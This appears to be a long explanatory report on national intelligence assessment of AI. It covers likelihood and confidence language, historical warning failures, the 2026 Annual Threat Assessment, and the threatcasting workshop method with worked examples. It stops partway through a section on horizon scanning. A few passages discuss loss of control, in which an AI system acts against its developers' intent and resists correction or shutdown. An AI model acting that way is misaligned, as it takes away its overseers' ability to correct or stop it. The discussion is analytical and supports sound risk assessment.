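# Threatcasting and the monitoring of AI progress in national intelligence assessment

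## Intelligence assessment, strategic warning and AI

An intelligence assessment is an intelligence agency's reasoned judgment for decision-makers, with a stated likelihood and level of confidence. Presidents, ministers and military commanders use these assessments when they have incomplete facts and other parties may be hiding the rest. For most of the twentieth century, agencies mainly assessed foreign armies, weapons programmes and the plans of hostile governments. They now also assess artificial intelligence (AI), whose progress could change the military and economic standing of states within a few years.

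Two methods might help intelligence agencies. Threatcasting is a structured workshop in which participants imagine a specific threat about ten years ahead, then work backward to identify actions that could prevent it and signs that it is coming. Monitoring means continuously tracking AI capabilities, resources and incidents, so that analysts notice change as it happens. How much either method could add depends on how agencies reach their judgments and where warning has failed before.

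### From a question to a judgment

An assessment usually begins with a question from someone in government. The UK government expects analysts to help this "customer" refine the question and to answer it within the customer's timetable (*The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*). Suppose a minister asks whether a rival state will soon have an AI system that can break into power-grid networks by itself. Before anyone gathers information, the analyst and the minister have to agree whether "soon" means one year or five, and whether "by itself" allows a human to pick the target.

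Collection comes next, when information is gathered from open or secret sources. On the minister's question, these could be open sources such as scientific papers, company announcements and trade records of chip imports, or secret ones such as an intercepted message or an informant in a laboratory. Analysts also take part in collection, because they know which gaps matter and can ask collectors to fill them.

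Analysts then weigh the material. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this work in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must separate what their sources report from their own assumptions and conclusions. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* makes much the same distinction; PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts. In the power-grid case, an analyst with no source inside the rival's programme might assume that its engineers are a year behind published research. The analyst should then tell the minister that the whole judgment depends on that assumption.

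ODNI also asks analysts to set out other plausible hypotheses, including imagined futures, when a subject is complex or very uncertain, or when an improbable event would have large effects. Analysts should name the indicators that would make each hypothesis more or less likely. An indicator is something observable that analysts track over time to judge whether a threat is developing. The American standards therefore already allow for scenarios and monitoring, though they do not prescribe a method for either.

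The finished judgment includes two statements of uncertainty, which agencies take care to keep separate. One is the likelihood of the event, in this case that the rival will have the system by the agreed date. Analysts express likelihood in fixed phrases that correspond to ranges of probability. ODNI sets the American ranges, and the UK government sets out the British ones, which it calls the probability yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story.

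| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | about 55–75% |
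| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The US and UK scales are similar but differ in places. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, which most readers would probably find more alarming. The UK scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even has no phrase for it. The UK government prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a number such as 55 per cent would look more exact than the reasoning behind it.

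Confidence describes how well supported a judgment is, so an analyst could think it likely that the rival will build its power-grid weapon but hold that view with low confidence. ODNI bases confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. British analysts rate their confidence as High, Moderate or Low after examining the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. AI changes so quickly that even excellent sources may support only a moderate rating.

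In practice, analysts follow the rules loosely. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, counts the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among those that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate preceded the 2003 war and was wrong, and in 2004 Congress responded by ordering checks on how agencies express uncertainty. More recently, a practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, recalled thousands of assessments and reckoned that a tiny percentage had used the ODNI framework, although analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" all the time. If so, the reader of an American assessment cannot always tell whether "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent or has its everyday meaning.

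### What there is to warn about

Strategic warning is notice of a major threat early enough for a government to change policy or prepare. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is close, with enough detail about time, place or method for defenders to react. A judgment in mid-1941 that Japan would probably go to war with the United States within a year would have been strategic warning, while a later report that Japanese carriers were steaming towards Hawaii would have been tactical warning. A government needs strategic warning about AI to pass laws, train staff or harden its networks before a dangerous capability spreads, because these measures take time.

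Intelligence agencies face two kinds of unknowns about AI. Secrets are facts that someone knows and an agency could in principle obtain, such as the number of advanced chips in a foreign laboratory or the results of its internal tests. Other questions, which writers on intelligence often call mysteries, have no answer yet. For example, even the engineers who build AI systems do not know when those systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers. Better collection can uncover a secret, but it can only narrow the range of possible answers to a mystery, so analysts have to rely on forecasts, scenarios and indicators to watch.

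Threats also differ from risks. In the profession's usual sense, a threat combines the capability to do harm with the intent to do it. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) uses this idea in the foreword to its March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, where it promises early warning of changes to "adversary intent and capabilities". A risk does not require an adversary. The leading example is loss of control of an AI system, in which the system acts in ways its developers and operators did not intend and they can no longer reliably correct or stop it. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) describes even the most advanced AI models as having failure modes that are unpredictable and hard to fix. This is far from evidence that a serious loss of control is near, but it does mean that an agency could monitor every hostile government skilfully and still miss a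 danger that began with a fault in an AI system.

### Where warning fails

Warning can fail at three points. Agencies may not collect the information. Analysts may have it but misread it, or may never imagine the threat it points to. Leaders may receive a sound warning and do nothing. Most real failures involve more than one of these problems, and the two best-known American cases of the 1940s combine them in different proportions.

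On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, found that American officials had a great deal of information before the attack but lacked the date, the exact targets and a sound estimate of how desperate and daring Japan's leaders were. Better intelligence collection might have supplied the date and the targets, but the leaders' daring was a matter of judgment, which American officials got badly wrong.

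Wohlstetter's explanation distinguishes signals from noise. A signal is information that points to the coming event, and noise is information that points elsewhere. *Roberta Wohlstetter*, from History News Network, reports that some intelligence marked Pearl Harbor as a possible target, while other intelligence suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had lowered the Americans' guard, and planners had trouble believing that Japan would begin a war it could not hope to win. The signals were also scattered among several agencies. According to *Pearl Harbor*, Stanford University Press's page for the book, bureaucracy delayed some signals and security rules suppressed others, so nobody at the centre put them together.

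The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword, thought the greatest danger was "a poverty of expectations". Officials watch a few hazards because they are familiar, whether or not they are likely. Methods such as threatcasting, which have agencies deliberately imagine threats, are meant to correct this. More sensors and sources would not help, and might make the problem worse by adding noise.

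Schelling also explained why leaders fail to act. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he lists procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. People also hesitate until they are sure that the moment has come, and by then it has usually passed. Analysts face a similar choice. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies decision analysis to Pearl Harbor, considers an analyst who has seen some signals and must either alert the decision-maker at once or wait to learn more. She starts with prior probabilities for the possible scenarios, revises them as signals arrive, and takes account of how fast the crisis is moving. Waiting improves her evidence but leaves the defenders less time to respond. Warning early produces more false alarms, and repeated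 false alarms can lead decision-makers to discount later warnings, as happened at Pearl Harbor.

The American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb went wrong at an earlier stage. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a text from the late 1940s reproduced by Atomic Archive, acknowledges that the estimators could not determine the exact state of the Soviet project. They consulted geologists, read the published literature and used what field reports they had. They concluded that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

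The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. The Wilson Center, in *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, puts the error at nearly three years, but measured against mid-1953 it was nearly four. More troubling, the test came some ten months before the earliest date the estimators had considered possible, so an official who had planned for their whole range would still have been surprised.

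Missing information explains part of this. According to *JOE-1* (2009), a historical notice whose title is the American name for the test, US analysts did not yet know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, so they could not allow for the help this gave the Soviets. They may also have read too much into the information they had. They had heard that slow progress was seriously worrying the top Soviet leaders in mid-1947, which suggests a programme in difficulty but could equally have meant that Moscow was about to drive it harder.

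The American surveillance system for nuclear tests detected the Soviet explosion within days, according to *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (Invention & Technology), and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, and three weeks after the explosion, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 "as the most probable date" for the first Soviet bomb (National Security Archive). Other people in the government already knew about the test, but nobody had told these analysts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes an office that had isolated itself from almost the entire defence and foreign-policy establishment.

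The National Security Archive says the surprise helped prompt NSC 68, an interagency report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending to offset Stalin's bomb. With a better estimate, the government could have begun debating that spending before it lost its nuclear monopoly.

### AI in the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The Annual Threat Assessment is the U.S. intelligence agencies' public account of the dangers facing the country, which they submit each year under an act of Congress. The 2026 edition runs to 34 pages and deals mainly with the coming year. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists strategic warning as one of its purposes.

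AI takes up about a page. The agencies call it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and write about it mainly as a contest between countries. They say that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, that China is the most capable competitor and aims to take the lead by 2030, and that the advanced chips behind the largest models come from only a few regions. AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars. It could also help design weapons, affect cyber operations on both sides and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The agencies write very little about dangers that could arise without an enemy. They think it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines, and they want careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment.

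The agencies attach neither a phrase from the likelihood scale nor a statement of confidence to any of this. Elsewhere in the document they do commit themselves, projecting that the number of missiles able to strike the American homeland will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and assessing that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. The only date in the AI passage is 2030, which is Beijing's target. A member of Congress who read the passage would not learn how likely the agencies consider any of the dangers, when to expect them, or which observation would change the agencies' minds.

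The agencies do not name any AI company or frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They also do not mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, or automated AI research, in which AI systems develop new AI systems. The pages on cyber attacks and on weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI either. The omission is odd in the pages on weapons of mass destruction, because the agencies discuss synthetic biology and genomic editing there and concede that dual-use technologies make it harder for them to detect what weapons programmes are doing.

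Tulsi Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, went somewhat further when she presented the assessment to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March as Director of National Intelligence. She gave a likelihood, telling senators that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, and cited an August 2025 extortion campaign in which the attackers used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One, in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), described that campaign as China-run, but in the official transcript Gabbard refers only to "cyber actors". She also warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is close to a description of loss of control, but she gave no probability for it.

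Outside reactions were mixed. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praise the technology pages for connecting AI to the defence of critical infrastructure. This seems generous, since the AI passage has only half a sentence on cyber operations and does not mention infrastructure. Defense One and Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, both point out that the assessment no longer covers AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence officials had discussed at length before the same committee in 2024. Defense One mentions this omission alongside the administration's dismantling of work against misinformation, which suggests a link but does not prove one. Under ODNI's own standards, agencies should explain how a major judgment differs from the one they published before. They give no explanation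 here, so a reader cannot tell whether they think the danger has shrunk or have merely stopped writing about it.

An unclassified document is a poor guide to everything the agencies know. The National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that coordinated this one, gives policymakers more in classified settings. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, also issued a statement on AI in June 2026. But most legislators and all citizens must still rely on the public assessment, and its treatment of AI counts as strategic warning only in the loosest sense.

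### Why AI is an unusual subject for agencies

Private companies, some of the most important of them American, build the leading AI models, whereas the Soviet bomb was a state project behind a closed border. These companies decide what to train, which tests to run before release and how much of the results to publish. The capabilities of the best unreleased system are therefore secret, but the secret is held by firms with shareholders and competitors, and the habits of spying on a foreign ministry do not transfer to them. Some of the best-informed people on the subject may be company staff who have never met an intelligence analyst.

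Another difficulty is that developers release new frontier models several times a year, while the Annual Threat Assessment appears only once a year. The 2026 edition used information up to 14 March. A judgment about what AI systems can do may be out of date before the next edition, and an analyst who repeats it would be making the same mistake as the CIA office that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb after it had already been tested. ODNI expects analysts to say when a judgment has changed, which requires someone to have reviewed it.

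Some of the danger may also originate in the United States. If an American company lost control of a model on its own servers, the harm could be national in scale, yet there would be no foreign capability or hostile intent for an agency to detect. US law limits what the agencies can do at home. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any internal security functions, and Executive Order 12333 restricts what all the agencies may collect about US citizens and companies. These limits protect Americans from their own intelligence services, but they may make it legally simpler for an American analyst to learn about an AI laboratory in Beijing than about one in San Francisco.

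## How threatcasting works

Threatcasting began at Intel, the American chip maker, where Brian David Johnson was chief futurist in the early 2000s. Intel took about ten years to design, develop and deploy a microprocessor, so it had to work out what people would want from computers a decade later. Johnson developed a process called futurecasting to do this. Threatcasting grew out of futurecasting in 2007, according to Johnson and Vanatta's *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* It applies similar steps to futures that an organisation wants to prevent.

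The US Air Force Academy soon used threatcasting to explore cyber warfare and autonomous weapons, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to look at wildfires and earthquakes, as Johnson, Vanatta and Coon recount in *Threatcasting* (2021), a handbook of the method. In August 2016, 25 people from government, the armed forces, universities and industry took part in a threatcasting workshop. Its findings appear in *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017), from the Army Cyber Institute, a US Army think tank at West Point. Arizona State University opened its Threatcasting Lab in February 2017, with Johnson as director and Natalie Vanatta, an Army cyber officer with a doctorate in mathematics, as senior adviser.

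*Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018), a technical note for military modellers, divides the method into four phases. Participants absorb expert material (research synthesis), turn it into a story about a future threat (futurecasting) and work back from the story to the present (time-phased alternative-action definition). The organisers then look for patterns across all the stories and write a report (synthesis). The participants' work takes one or two days, and the organisers' takes months.

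The technical note illustrates each phase with Threatcasting West 2017, a two-day workshop in Tempe, Arizona, on the use of AI as a weapon. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), the workshop's official report, states that 47 participants produced 22 futures set in 2027. Most of the participants it names came from the Army, West Point, the Secret Service and Arizona State University, with a few from companies such as Lockheed Martin.

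### Research synthesis

Before a session, the organisers choose a few themes. They ask senior leaders in the field and prominent thinkers outside it what worries them most and what they think everyone has neglected. They keep the list short because groups with a broad subject lose focus and produce less detailed futures. Vanatta and Johnson (2020), in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting*, describe how people commonly try to model every possible threat at once.

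An expert on each theme then records a talk of 10 to 15 minutes on where the field may go over the next ten years. Threatcasting West had six talks. Genevieve Bell spoke on how to question AI, Sam Harris on whether people can build it without losing control of it, and David Gioe on cyber technology and intelligence gathering. Paul Thomas covered economics and Andre LeBlanc covered AI in industry. Vanatta, one of the organisers, gave the sixth, a survey of expert interviews about cyber growth and people's relationship with machines.

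This stage borrows from the Delphi method, in which researchers question experts separately over several rounds and combine their answers. Delphi studies usually aim for consensus, but the designers of threatcasting want experts who contradict one another. According to *Thinking Like a Futurist* (Brown, 2021), a doctoral dissertation on the method, the speakers deliberately do not confer. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly and an engineer who expects it to spread fast can both supply material for the same story.

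After the talks, participants split into groups of three or four and stay in them for the rest of the session. Vanatta and Johnson chose this size so that everyone gets to speak and the group can argue a point through. Each group mixes ages, backgrounds and levels of education. Most members must be practitioners who know how to disrupt a threat or recover from one, because the later phases require that knowledge. The organisers add a few outsiders, trained futurists and young people for a fresh view.

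Each group fills in a workbook with the important points from each talk, what each point could lead to, whether that would be good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. "We" can mean the group, its members' organisations or all of humanity. The result is a numbered list of points for each expert. At Threatcasting West, the six lists had between 10 and 20 points each, 90 in all.

### Futurecasting

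The groups now roll dice to decide which points their story must include. Vanatta and Johnson say this widens the range of futures and stops participants from picking points that suit a future they already have in mind. According to the workbook, groups have five minutes for the rolls and needn't worry if the points conflict. The six lists at Threatcasting West allowed more than nine million combinations of one point from each list.

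The dice remove bias only from the choice among points already on the lists. Before anyone rolls, the organisers pick the experts, and the participants decide which of the experts' remarks to write down. Brown accepts that this pool of expertise is "arguably not a random" one and defends the choice as deliberate. If no expert mentions a danger, it can enter a story only through the participants' own knowledge.

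The story is about one person in one place who experiences the threat. Participants give the person a name, a family, a job and a community, then describe what happens when the threat arrives. Johnson calls the result a science fiction prototype. Writing it forces participants to work out details that they could skip if they only had to agree that "AI will endanger critical infrastructure". To describe an engineer's Tuesday morning during a blackout, for example, they must decide what failed, who noticed and whom the engineer called. Leaders can also grasp a story quickly.

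Each event added to a story makes it more vivid but less probable, because all the events must happen for the story to come true. The technical note does not discuss this drawback. If a story needs five independent events, each with an even chance, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3 per cent. Vanatta and Johnson do not claim to predict, and they treat all the futures from a workshop as relevant, but a reader gripped by one of these futures could still think it likely.

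After describing the event, the group retells it from the adversary's side. The workbook has questions about the barriers the adversary must overcome, the technology it can already use, the partners it needs, how it will pay for the operation and the training its people require. Each group chooses two and has 15 minutes to answer them. Vanatta and Johnson want participants to understand the adversary's motives and how it would define success. The answers also describe preparations that an intelligence agency might detect, such as a search for specialists or a deal with a manufacturer.

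The form used on the second day at Threatcasting West assumed an adversary. Groups rolled a die to decide whether their person faced a criminal organisation or a state-sponsored one, and there was no option for an accident, such as loss of control of an AI system. The method does allow stories about accidents. In one from the first day, titled *A Hole in the Heart* in the official report, a Nigerian mother discovers that the AI doctors everyone trusts have a flaw that is killing babies. But an agency worried about loss of control would have to change the form, or its participants would spend much of their time inventing adversaries.

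Moderators, usually trained futurists, go from group to group and question whether each story is plausible. The workbook tells participants to pause halfway and call over a moderator for a debate.

### Why ten years

The stories are set about ten years ahead. Most governments, chief executives, projects and bosses don't last that long, so participants can set aside their present loyalties and worries. An officer imagining 2027 in 2017, for example, did not have to defend a programme that would have ended by then. Ten years is also close enough for current research to be relevant, and Johnson and colleagues add in the handbook that it leaves time to prevent the future the group has described. For the Army, ten years fell in a gap between the period its operational forces planned for and the more distant one its Training and Doctrine Command studied.

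These are good reasons for choosing a time horizon that frees the imagination, but they have little to do with how fast a particular technology changes. Ten years suited Intel because a chip took about that long to develop. Frontier AI models change much faster, so an agency would soon have to revisit a ten-year story about AI. It would need signs that could appear in the first year or two, which makes the next phase especially important.

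### Gill's story

Group 1214 at Threatcasting West rolled dice to select six points. The first three were that AI is another expression of what it means to be human, that developers are in an unregulated race to build the first super-AI, and that Defence Department staff with security clearances face growing danger from adversaries. The other three were that organisations must rethink their economic and risk models, that the next generation of AI will learn and adapt on its own and its systems will merge in some way into a "singularity", and that a society of separatists will reject AI and digital life entirely.

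The group used these to create Gill, a technology billionaire who leads a team of American researchers building an AI to distribute electricity more efficiently in cities. A childhood friend who is president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country persuades Gill to move the team there with an offer of enormous government support.

The AI comes online in 2027. The researchers soon learn that the host government is using it to direct an army of robots that has begun attacking a neighbouring country's infrastructure. The attack appears to use Gill's software, because it is designed to cause as much disruption as possible in the urban electricity grid. Gill's friend has been passing the technology to the government all along. The researchers, now in danger, ask the United States for help, and the host country invades a second neighbour.

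When the group looked at the plot from the host government's side, it identified a lack of expertise in AI and robotics as the main barrier, which is why the government needed the Americans. The government also had to build up its own research capability and find an industrial partner willing to make the robots without arousing suspicion.

Some of the dice rolls had little visible effect on the story. The separatists do not appear in the plot as Vanatta and Johnson tell it, although the group did call its story "Revenge of the Luddites". Other rolls clearly shaped the plot. Without the point about a race to build super-AI, the group might never have asked why a rich country with few engineers would want to import a whole research team.

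### Gates and flags

In time-phased alternative-action definition, the group works back from the event to the present and places two kinds of markers on the years in between. The technique comes from backcasting, in which planners usually start from a future they want and work out how to reach it, but threatcasting starts from a future they want to avoid.

A gate is an action that defenders control and that could disrupt the threat, reduce the harm or help people recover. Defenders include governments, armed forces and companies. A flag is an event or advance outside their control that shows the imagined future is approaching. Vanatta and Johnson add that a flag should have an irreversible effect on that future. Participants using the workbook also set milestones, which are objectives for the next four and eight years.

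Group 1214 proposed three gates:

- Governments, with help from universities and industry, learn which AI research has both civilian and military uses. They can then identify work that someone could turn into a weapon, warn the researchers and show them how to protect themselves.
- A "call to action" persuades countries to secure their infrastructure and build backups for critical systems, sharing solutions as they go.
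- AI research becomes an open, collective effort that no single country or company controls.

The warning to researchers fits the story well. If someone had told Gill in 2018 how a foreign army might use grid-control software, he might have stayed at home. Backup systems would also have limited the damage to the neighbouring country. The proposal for open research is much weaker. Vanatta and Johnson call it aspirational, and it also conflicts with the group's plot. The host government's main obstacle was its lack of expertise, and open research would have given it much of that expertise.

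The group also named three flags:

- Economic incentives drive AI development, as market forces and public demand speed it up.
- AI and other technologies become so widely available that private companies can run space, cyber and other operations as well as states can, and companies rather than governments begin to drive national and international policy.
- The host country's ends do not match its means, because it has plenty of money but little technology of its own and limited regional influence.

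None of these passes the method's own test. Economic incentives are a condition rather than an event. Companies were already investing in AI when the group met, and LeBlanc had just given a talk about AI in industry. The group set no amount of money or date, so nobody could tell when the flag had appeared. Defenders also have some control over these incentives, since governments subsidise and tax research and companies decide what to fund. The incentives are also reversible, because investors can lose interest.

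The growth of private power comes closer, because an analyst could record the day a company first did something only states had done before, such as launching its own spy satellite, and that capability would be hard to take away. But the group described a long cultural shift, and analysts could disagree for years about whether it had happened.

The story begins with a mismatch between the host country's ends and means, which the defenders cannot control. A country could have more money than engineers for decades without building a robot army.

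The flags also don't help an analyst distinguish one future from another, which ODNI's indicators are supposed to do. Investment in AI would probably grow whether Gill's software became a weapon or only kept the lights on, so an analyst who saw it growing would learn almost nothing about which future was coming.

The group's account of the host government's problems contains better material. The government needed foreign experts and a supply of robots, and both leave traces. An analyst could rewrite the flag about ends and means like this:

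> By the end of 2024, a government with no domestic team able to build grid-control AI has brought at least ten foreign AI engineers to a state university, and within a year of their arrival its defence ministry, or a company it owns, has ordered at least 500 uncrewed ground vehicles.

The figures are examples, and specialists would have to set them. But two analysts with the same evidence should now agree on whether the flag has appeared. They could look for the engineers in university announcements, professional profiles and visa records, and for the vehicles in procurement notices and trade data. The flag is also nearly irreversible, because knowledge stays behind when engineers leave. Washington might have had a gate earlier, in refusing permission to export the software, but that gate closes at roughly the point the flag marks.

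It would still produce errors, because a government might hire engineers to improve its grid and buy vehicles to patrol its border, with no connection between the two. The flag would then justify a closer look but not a conclusion. In Gill's story, the industrial partner was there to hide the robots, so open records might show the engineers but not the army. An agency would need secret sources to find the army.

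### What other groups wrote

The flags in other groups' workbooks, which the official report reproduces, vary widely in quality, and some are as careless as Group 1214's. Group 67, which imagined malware in computer chips implanted in people, listed "bureaucracy" and society's growing dependence on AI as flags. Group 4 imagined criminals manipulating a digital currency and listed a "movement to crypto currency".

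Group 93 did better. It invented Harriet, a programmer at Goldman Sachs whom a Russian gang blackmails into inserting code into the bank's trading system. One of its flags was that the governments of major cities around the world, under pressure from citizens frightened by terrorism, would install cameras and sensors that identify people's phones. An analyst could count these cities. The group did not say how many would be enough, but a number would be easy to add.

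Group 5 misunderstood the exercise. Its main character was a Chinese officer who secretly helped terrorists smuggle nuclear weapons into the United States. The workbook asks for gates that defenders control, but the group listed the attacker's moves, including using terrorists as a distraction and staging an AI attack on Chinese citizens to make China look like a victim. Its milestones were largely steps in the officer's plot. The scenario might help an analyst think about deception, but a defender could not act on any of the gates.

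The workbook may partly explain why some flags are vague. It has a space for the party responsible for each gate, and several groups' pages also have one for each flag, which is odd because defenders do not control flags. It has no space for a date, a threshold or a source of evidence. If it did, participants would have to notice vague flags while they were still in the room and could fix them.

At the end of a round, each group presents its story to the whole room, and the discussion often produces more gates and flags. Practice should also help. Vanatta and Johnson recommend repeating futurecasting and the work back from it three or four times, with new dice rolls each time, so that participants get used to the materials and the moderators can push them further. Threatcasting West seems to have run only about two rounds. Its 47 participants, in groups of three or four, would have made at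 least 12 groups, and they produced 22 futures, fewer than two per group. Gill's story comes from the second day's workbook, so group 1214 may have written those flags near the end of its practice.

### Synthesis and the final report

After the participants leave, the organisers read every workbook. They look for patterns in the stories, contradictions with the expert talks, and important points that no group used. After Threatcasting West, four researchers spent 30 days doing this separately, without sharing their thoughts, so that a dominant personality could not steer the others. They then met for a day to compare results and argue about how to group them, and spent 60 more days on research and writing.

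They settled on three threats: surveillance and coercion by AI, the "AI weapons factory", and careless destabilisation of national security. Gill's story became the main illustration of the weapons factory. Johnson and colleagues point out in the official report that a traditional munitions plant is a physical place with measurable signs of what it makes, whereas AI weapons are harder to track. This idea is more useful to an intelligence agency than any of group 1214's flags, and it emerged only when researchers compared the story with others.

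The number of stories about a threat does not measure its likelihood. More than ten science fiction prototypes dealt with surveillance and coercion, and the official report calls this the clearest threat to emerge. But the organisers had set weaponised AI as the subject, and one of the six talks was about spying. If they had heard other speakers, the same 47 people might have written mostly about a different threat.

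The researchers also change the stories. In the official report, Gill has become a millionaire, his AI is meant to manage the world's energy and end climate change, and the narrative follows his friend Ahmed, the university president. Vanatta and Johnson acknowledge that researchers add facts and details from their own expertise. This is reasonable in a report meant to persuade, but an intelligence analyst has to separate sources from interpretation. The official report makes that possible by printing raw workbooks in its appendices, where readers can see what other groups wrote before the researchers changed it.

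Few senior leaders will read 170 pages, so the organisers turned the surveillance theme into *Engineering a Traitor*, a four-page comic in which an AI gradually changes what an Army captain believes until he becomes a danger to his own side. In an earlier comic, *Two Days After Tuesday*, terrorists make smart refrigerators order huge quantities of food, which clogs the supply chain and allows them to smuggle a radioactive bomb into New York. Cisco used it in 2017 to open a two-day meeting with executives from Citi, General Electric, Intel and other companies. According to Johnson and Vanatta, four of the five projects devised there received money on the spot. This is good evidence that the stories can move executives to act, but it doesn't show whether they acted on the right threat.

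Johnson and Vanatta acknowledge that threatcasting sessions cover only the areas their organisers select, and that participants cannot model a threat none of them can imagine. Johnson and Vanatta doubt that participants in a 1935 session would have foreseen the atomic bombs of 1945.

### Changes since 2018

The 2021 handbook has six phases, numbered zero to five. Phase Zero covers preparation, which the technical note had treated as background. Organisers must now write down the topic, a specific research question and the area where the findings will be used. Phases One to Four keep roughly the same order, and delivering the results is now separate from the analysis, in Phase Five. Johnson and colleagues insist that users complete every phase in order. They also give instructions for large groups, small groups and a person working alone, although a lone analyst would lose the disagreement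 that the mixed groups are meant to supply.

Phase Zero is probably the most valuable change for an intelligence agency. A group asked "How might AI threaten us?" could go in any direction. With a narrower question, such as "How could a state without its own AI industry acquire autonomous weapons by 2036, and what could export officials do about it?", the organisers know which experts to invite and who should receive the answer. Brown found this phase as important as the workshop and the analysis, and treats the client as the real gatekeeper, since a gate is of little use to a client who has no power over it.

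The analysis has also become more explicit. Johnson now teaches it in three rounds, in which analysts first clean and summarise the data, then look for patterns, and finally search for findings nobody has noted before. Brown still found very little published on how to do this. He quotes Johnson's remark that for years he "would never show my clients how the sausage is made", and that the clients never minded.

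Brown tried to fill the gap by testing two approaches. In a project on cyberspace and weapons of mass destruction, he labelled passages in the stories and drew themes from the labels. In a project on American extremism, he started with existing theories of radicalisation and checked whether the stories fitted them. He also asked four experienced threatcasting analysts to think aloud as they worked through the same three scenarios. Brown expected their techniques to be similar because Johnson had trained them all, and they were. Johnson also sat on the committee that supervised the dissertation, so it is a careful insider's account, not an independent test of the method.

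Starting from a theory is closer to how agencies already weigh rival hypotheses. An analyst who believes only large states can build robot armies could test that belief against Gill's story, in which a small state builds one by hiring foreigners. The story is fiction, so it cannot disprove the belief, but it can give the analyst a reason to check which small states have started hiring foreigners.

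## How threatcasting differs from scenario planning, wargaming and forecasting

Intelligence agencies studied the future long before threatcasting existed, and they can still use several older methods. Suppose a minister asks what would happen if a rival state automated AI research first, which might let it pull ahead of everyone else. Each method would give a different kind of answer, because each addresses a slightly different question.

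| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Research papers, patents, news, job advertisements and other material from many fields | A list of early signs of change | What is new that we may have overlooked? |
| Delphi survey | Separate answers from a panel of experts over several rounds | A range of estimates, with reasons for the disagreements | What do experts think once they have seen one another's reasons? |
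| Scenario planning | A few major uncertainties and the ways each could turn out | Several contrasting futures | What could happen, and would our plans survive it? |
| Wargaming | A crisis, and people who play the decision-makers | A record of choices, disputes and missing capabilities | What would we do, and how might others respond? |
| Probability forecasting | A precisely worded question and the evidence on it | A probability that someone can score later | How likely is this by a given date? |
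| Threatcasting | Expert talks, dice rolls and practitioners' knowledge | Stories about one person, with gates and flags | How could a threat reach us, and what could stop it or reveal it? |

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older way of sorting methods for studying the future, by whether people want to know what will happen, what can happen or how to reach a particular target. Forecasters try to work out what will happen, while scenario planners and wargamers explore what can happen. People use backcasting to work out how to reach a target. Participants in a workshop that RAND (2025) describes, for example, used it to look for paths to a hopeful future with AI. Threatcasting combines backcasting with exploring what can happen.

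### Horizon scanning and Delphi surveys

Horizon scanning is a broad search for early signs of change that nobody has asked about yet. In monitoring, analysts track indicators they have already chosen. On the minister's question, someone scanning might notice that a foreign state laboratory has stopped advertising for junior programmers, or that a provincial government has approved an unusually large data centre. Neither proves anything, but an analyst who knows the country could look into both.

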